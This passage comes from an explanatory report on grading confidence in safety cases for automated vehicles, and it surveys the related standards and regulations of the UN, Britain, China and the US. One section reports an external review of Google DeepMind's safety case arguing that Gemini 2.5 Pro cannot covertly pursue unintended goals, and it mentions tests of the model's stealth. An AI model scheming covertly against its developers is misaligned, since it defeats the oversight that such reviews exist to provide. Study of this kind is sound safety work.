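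The complaint about extra work is easier to examine. In June 2026, Diemert and Weber estimated the effort needed for Hobbs and Lloyd's Bayesian networks, a Dempster-Shafer method by Idmessaoud and colleagues, and their own Certus language. They modelled arguments with between 2 and 615 claims and pieces of evidence, and took a size of about 350 as typical of published cases. In the worst case, the assessor sets every parameter by hand. In the average case, software supplies defaults for four argument steps in five. For the typical size, the estimates were:

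| Method | Decisions, worst case | Hours, worst case | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 971 | 18 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 1,716 | 34 | 735 | 26 |
| Certus | 10,141 | 270 | 390 | 13 |

Effort rises roughly in proportion to the size of the argument. In the average case, the largest argument would take 23 hours with Certus, 24 with a Bayesian network and 45 with the Dempster-Shafer method. The worst case for Certus is very high because an author could write a separate rule for every combination of its nine confidence levels. Its ready-made rules are meant to avoid this.

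The estimate of two days, which would be little work for a large safety case, is only a rough illustration. Diemert and Weber chose the times behind it by intuition, allowing five minutes to grade a piece of evidence and thirty seconds for each decision about how grades combine. At that rate, grading 132 pieces of evidence accounts for 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. At an hour each, which would be quick for a proper reading of the simulator study behind C3, the grading alone would take 132 hours. The analysis covers only effort, so it doesn't show whether the confidence figures stay accurate as arguments grow.

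### Two trials on frontier AI models

Researchers have recently tried these methods on safety cases for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* found credible probabilities very difficult to obtain. It still recommends assessing confidence with techniques like Assurance 2.0, because producing the estimates can improve the safety case.

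Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. Two of them weighed the evidence with confirmation theory, as Assurance 2.0 recommends.

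The two reviewers found that this made them examine the evidence from different angles, but the outputs were "not directly useful". The team reported its judgements in words because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. For example, it found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the same claim about actual use. The step from C2 to the road raises a similar question about whether test results hold in actual use.

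The team did not explore overall confidence further because the case still had unresolved defeaters and problems with its logic. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend fixing such problems before assessing overall confidence, and following that order here prevented anyone from attaching a credible-looking number to an incomplete argument. The review also advises outsiders to judge for themselves which parts are weakest before they read the developer's assessment.

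### Recording how well founded a grade is

Two assessors might both give C3 a grade of 0.90, one after checking sixty test logs and the other after a conversation with the simulator's supplier. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, object that the number doesn't reveal this difference and that calculations don't carry it upwards. They propose four criteria for strong knowledge:

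| Criterion | What an assessor should check |
|---|---|
| Direction | The evidence consistently points one way, there is enough of it, and someone has looked for evidence against the claim |
| Interpretation | The meaning of the evidence is clear, and someone has looked for biases and hidden assumptions |
| Source | The source is trustworthy and has no conflict of interest, or an independent party has verified the evidence |
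| Method | The method is recognised and correctly applied, or independent experts have approved it |

If the evidence meets all four, the assessor marks the claim as true or false. Otherwise the claim is uncertain, unless the developer can treat it as an assumption that someone can enforce or monitor. A conclusion also becomes uncertain if the justification for an argument step is false or uncertain.

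Hafver and colleagues demonstrate this with a learned tool that looks for cracks in images. The top claim is that the tool performs as well as an expert inspecting the structure in person. The example includes strong evidence that the tool matches experts who look at the same images, but experts might find more cracks on site, so the top claim remains uncertain. The objection about dummies would likewise leave C3 uncertain, and therefore also the top claim of the pedestrian case.

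This is a clear way to communicate doubt, but it gives the same result for one small open question as for fifty large ones. Hafver and colleagues accept this because they think nobody should accept an argument with any remaining uncertainty. They mention, but warn against, a probabilistic version in which a claim has a probability of 0.5 if its justification fails. In the pedestrian example, this version would give 0.97 × 0.77 + 0.5 × 0.23 = 0.86, and more than a tenth of that figure would come from the convention of representing ignorance as 0.5.

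They haven't tested their approach on real cases. Still, a developer could write short answers to the four questions beside each grade without adopting the rest of the method. The question about conflicts of interest would be particularly useful for grades the developer's own staff chose.

### Which uses have support?

There is some support for using grades to record doubts, question evidence and decide where to work next. The two trials on AI models suggest that trying to choose a grade can lead people to examine an argument more carefully, although neither trial compared this with a review that used no grades. It is also reasonable to use grades to compare two versions of the same case if the same assessors grade both with the same rule, and if plausible changes to the grades don't alter which version scores higher.

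Grades have no comparable support as estimates of risk. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest combining confidence with the risk if the argument is right and the risk if it is wrong:

overall risk = P × risk if right + (1 − P) × risk if wrong.

Suppose the pedestrian collision rate is one per million kilometres if the argument is right and ten if it is wrong. With P at 0.746, the overall rate is 3.3 per million kilometres. But the calibration errors described earlier put P anywhere from 0.541 to 0.867, which moves the overall rate from 5.1 down to 2.2. The formula is correct, but the accuracy of its result depends on P and on the guessed collision rate if the argument is wrong.

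Nobody has shown that systems whose safety cases score above any particular figure are safe enough, so there is no support for a fixed pass mark for release. There is also no evidence that a company whose case scores 0.80 has a safer vehicle than one whose case scores 0.75. The difference in scores could come from the assessors, the combination rule or the way each company divided its claims.

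## What do standards, industry guidance and regulators ask for?

Regulators are starting to require safety cases for automated driving without requiring confidence grades. New UN rules require manufacturers to submit a safety case, and the main industry standards already called for one. Their public descriptions mention no scale for grading confidence. Part 2 of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 comes closest, with an uncertainty field for each piece of evidence.

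### Standards for automated driving

UL 4600 requires a safety case. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) describes the safety case as based on claims, with structured arguments and evidence, and covering the vehicle, the infrastructure and the developer's processes. The developer can choose the notation. UL 4600 also covers the qualification of tools, which matters for C3 because the simulator is a tool. The numbers UL 4600 uses are safety performance indicators, which measure how the vehicle behaves. Under UL 4600, a developer could submit the pedestrian case with or without the grade of 0.90 for C3.

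ISO/TS 5083:2025 gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating the safety of an ADS. Mudunuri and colleagues report that it defines the safety case as proof of acceptable safety for specific features and environments, and includes risk criteria and validation metrics. The scope published by BSI, the British standards body, covers level 3 systems, which may hand control back to a person, and level 4 systems, which don't rely on one. It exempts systems already in operation or under development before publication, including existing driverless services.

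ISO/PAS 8800:2024 covers AI components in road vehicles and includes a section on assurance arguments for them. In the pedestrian case, it would apply to the network that detects people. An argument about that network would form one branch beneath the claims about the whole vehicle. The published scope does not mention a confidence scale.

MISRA, a consortium best known for its C coding rules, offers suggestions rather than requirements in *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), which presents its claims in GSN. The top claim is that "all appropriate measures" have been taken to prevent a transport service from harming people. Three subclaims apply this to the vehicle, its occupants, and the road network with its supporting services. MISRA deliberately leaves out risk at this level, so the claim could be true of a vehicle that exceeds the limit on pedestrian collisions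 if its developer had followed every relevant law and standard. A grade of 0.90 for the claim would express confidence that the appropriate measures had been taken, not that the collision rate was within the limit.

The white paper is more useful on assumptions. It warns that the top claim could be false even if all three subclaims are true, because one organisation may rely on something that another doesn't do. For example, a developer might assume that the city keeps its street lights working, while the city assumes that driverless cars can see in the dark. MISRA points out that no organisation is responsible for checking such assumptions against each other. The side claim in the pedestrian case has the same gap if it covers only what the developer controls.

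### The AVSC best practice and the audit of Waymo

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group linked to SAE International, published a 21-page best practice in October 2025 on assessing safety case claims supported by evidence. According to its abstract, it contains principles, assessment criteria and examples, but the abstract does not list them. They are meant to make assessments structured, transparent and repeatable, and to help assessors find gaps and evaluate uncertainties. In the PAVEcast podcast episode *Substantiating Safety*, AVSC director Darcyne Foldenauer discusses the importance of linking evidence clearly to claims and the need for more consistent evaluation.

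"Evaluating uncertainties" could mean assigning grades or writing a paragraph about each doubt. For C3, an assessor might write that the paired tests used dummies and that nobody knows how much this matters. That would fit the abstract's description as well as a probability would.

TÜV SÜD checked Waymo's safety case programme against this best practice and the second part of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, and found that it satisfied both. Waymo reports that the auditors reviewed its policy documents, from creating claims and identifying evidence to managing the whole process, and interviewed staff to check that the company applies the policies consistently. These two checks resemble the distinction between procedural and implementation support in Waymo's own scores.

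The audit covered the process for managing and assessing the safety case, and its result doesn't certify that the top claim is true.

Waymo announced the result less than three months after AVSC published its guidance, and the work had taken several months, so Waymo probably already worked in much the way the guidance recommends. The audit is still useful because an outsider has now checked that the process exists and that people use it.

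### The UN rules

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules consist of two instruments that share a technical basis. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places where an authority approves vehicles before sale, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a broader group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and it has no legal effect in a country until that country writes it into its own rules.

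Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of the text on 30 July. The text will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months (by the end of January 2027).

Britain's Department for Transport, in *Automated vehicles* (2026), describes the requirement as "a structured safety case with claims, arguments and evidence". The manufacturer must also have a safety management system and monitor its vehicles in service. According to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests.

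The draft rules cover all three subclaims of the pedestrian case. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the drafts, regulators are expected to audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions, which is close to C1. Validation should combine simulation, track tests and road tests, so C2 isn't enough on its own. For C3, the drafts set requirements on the credibility of simulation. In the draft global regulation, these sometimes include the qualifications of the people who work on the simulation tools.

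The top claim, that the system drives at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver", is less clear. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the American car industry, objected that the draft doesn't define this baseline or specify how to demonstrate that a system matches it. The objection is strong, and the lack of a definition affects grades too. One assessor might think that such a driver hits one pedestrian per million kilometres, while another might think it's one per ten million. They could agree about every piece of evidence and still give the top claim very different probabilities. In Assurance 2.0, the developer would first make the claim precise in a concretion step, and then defend the chosen limit separately.

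The approval authority reviews the safety case and accepts or rejects it. Without a common scale for confidence, one authority may accept a level of doubt that another would not. Countries that apply Regulation No. 185 recognise each other's approvals, so a lenient decision in one country can allow the vehicle to be sold in others. Grades would make such differences easier to see, though two authorities could grade the same evidence differently.

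A guidance document is meant to make decisions more consistent. According to the summary of the May draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the document explains how to structure a safety case and provide evidence for the requirements, without adding obligations. The forum could adopt it in March 2027.

Work on the next phase has already begun. Papers from an October 2026 meeting, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, show that parts of the assessment are still unsettled:

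- A British paper found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching provision for assessing them.
- An overview from the European Commission lists "safety case suitability testing and evidence generation" as needing further consideration.
- Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need requirements of their own.

### Britain

Britain plans to use the UN regulation for the technical approval of vehicles and to add its own authorisation for driving without a human. The Department for Transport published a draft Statement of Safety Principles for this authorisation in June 2026. Its ten principles cover behaviour such as predicting hazards, adapting to the weather and interacting safely with pedestrians. They don't mention a safety case or confidence. Any requirement for a safety case would come from the UN regulation, and the department has yet to consult on the details of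 authorisation.

The draft also sets no numerical target. The department argues that British trials are too small to show statistically whether a vehicle meets one, and that collision figures become available only after ministers have had to decide. Road mileage poses the same problem for the pedestrian claim.

Instead, the department reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as such drivers. A CAE author would have to justify this step. A vehicle that hits ten pedestrians per million kilometres, ten times the limit in the running example, has a 99.9% chance of hitting nobody during a 100-kilometre test. An examiner watching the test would notice hesitant braking and near misses, which are more common than collisions, but the author would still have to show how well these predict collisions.

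ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but calls for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. The consultation closed on 9 September, and CMS expects the full legal framework to take effect in the second half of 2027 (*UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

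### China

China plans to introduce a mandatory standard for automated driving systems in July 2027. China's representative told a UN working group in January 2026 that the national rules build on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions.

Li Jun, a professor at Tsinghua University and former chief engineer at the carmaker FAW's technical centre, describes the approach in Sina Auto's *中国工程院院士李骏：自动驾驶安全进入Safety Case时代* (2026). A company has to explain why its system is safe within the ODD, what arguments and data support this, what they depend on, and what risk remains. The standard will also legally require monitoring and reporting after release. Li's list covers claims, arguments and evidence, but not grades. Asking about remaining risk would bring out some of the same problems as a search for defeaters.

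### The United States

Li sees the UN, Chinese and American systems converging on safety cases, but the American position is less settled. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA asked for views on the draft global regulation and listed "a valid Safety Case" among the draft's requirements. No federal safety standard specifically for automated driving systems is in force.

American law makes this requirement awkward to adopt. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal safety standards must be objective enough for them to know whether they comply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that rules about safety cases and management systems regulate a company's internal processes, which goes beyond the traditional scope of these standards. It adds that such rules depend on judgement, and that third-party review doesn't remove this subjectivity. The Alliance's members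 have an interest in the outcome because they would have to do the extra work, but a confidence grade of 0.90 depends on judgement too. The Alliance suggests that documentation requirements may fit better in a separate regulation.

NHTSA is working on objective tests. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July that the agency would identify "behavioral competencies" and ways to measure them, so that a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). Officials want to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends.

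A manufacturer can be certain that a car passed a braking test without being certain that the car will rarely hit pedestrians. This is an example of Bloomfield and Rushby's distinction between "something measured" and "something useful". With fixed tests, the regulator has to justify the step from the measured result to the useful claim when it chooses the tests, and it would need much the same evidence about coverage as a developer needs for C1.

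NHTSA may still include safety cases in its voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026, it opened a consultation on updating the guidance, with "Safety Case" as one possible chapter. It is accepting comments until 31 July 2027.

### The requirements side by side

| Source | Status in December 2026 | Is a safety case required? | Is a format prescribed? | Must confidence be graded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
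| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | Yes | Claims, arguments and evidence, in any notation | No scale required |
| ISO/TS 5083:2025 | Voluntary guidance | Recommended | No notation in public summaries | No scale in the published scope |
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Voluntary specification | An assurance argument for AI components | No notation in the published scope | No scale in the published scope |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, second part | Voluntary standard | Specifies what an assurance case must contain | Required elements, in any notation | Uncertainty field for each piece of evidence, but no scale |
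| MISRA white paper | Suggestions | No | Examples in GSN | No |
| AVSC best practice | Voluntary guidance | Applies to existing safety cases | Claims supported by evidence | Assessors evaluate uncertainties; no public scale |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Expected to enter into force in early 2027 | Yes | Claims, arguments and evidence | No scale in official summaries |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted; needs national rules to take effect | Yes | Claims, arguments and evidence | No scale in official summaries |
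| British draft Statement of Safety Principles | Consultation closed | Not in the principles; required through the UN regulation | No | No |
| Chinese mandatory standard | Planned for July 2027 | Yes, according to Li | Arguments, data, assumptions and remaining risk, according to Li | Not in Li's description |
| US federal rules | In development | No; possible chapter in voluntary guidance | No | No |
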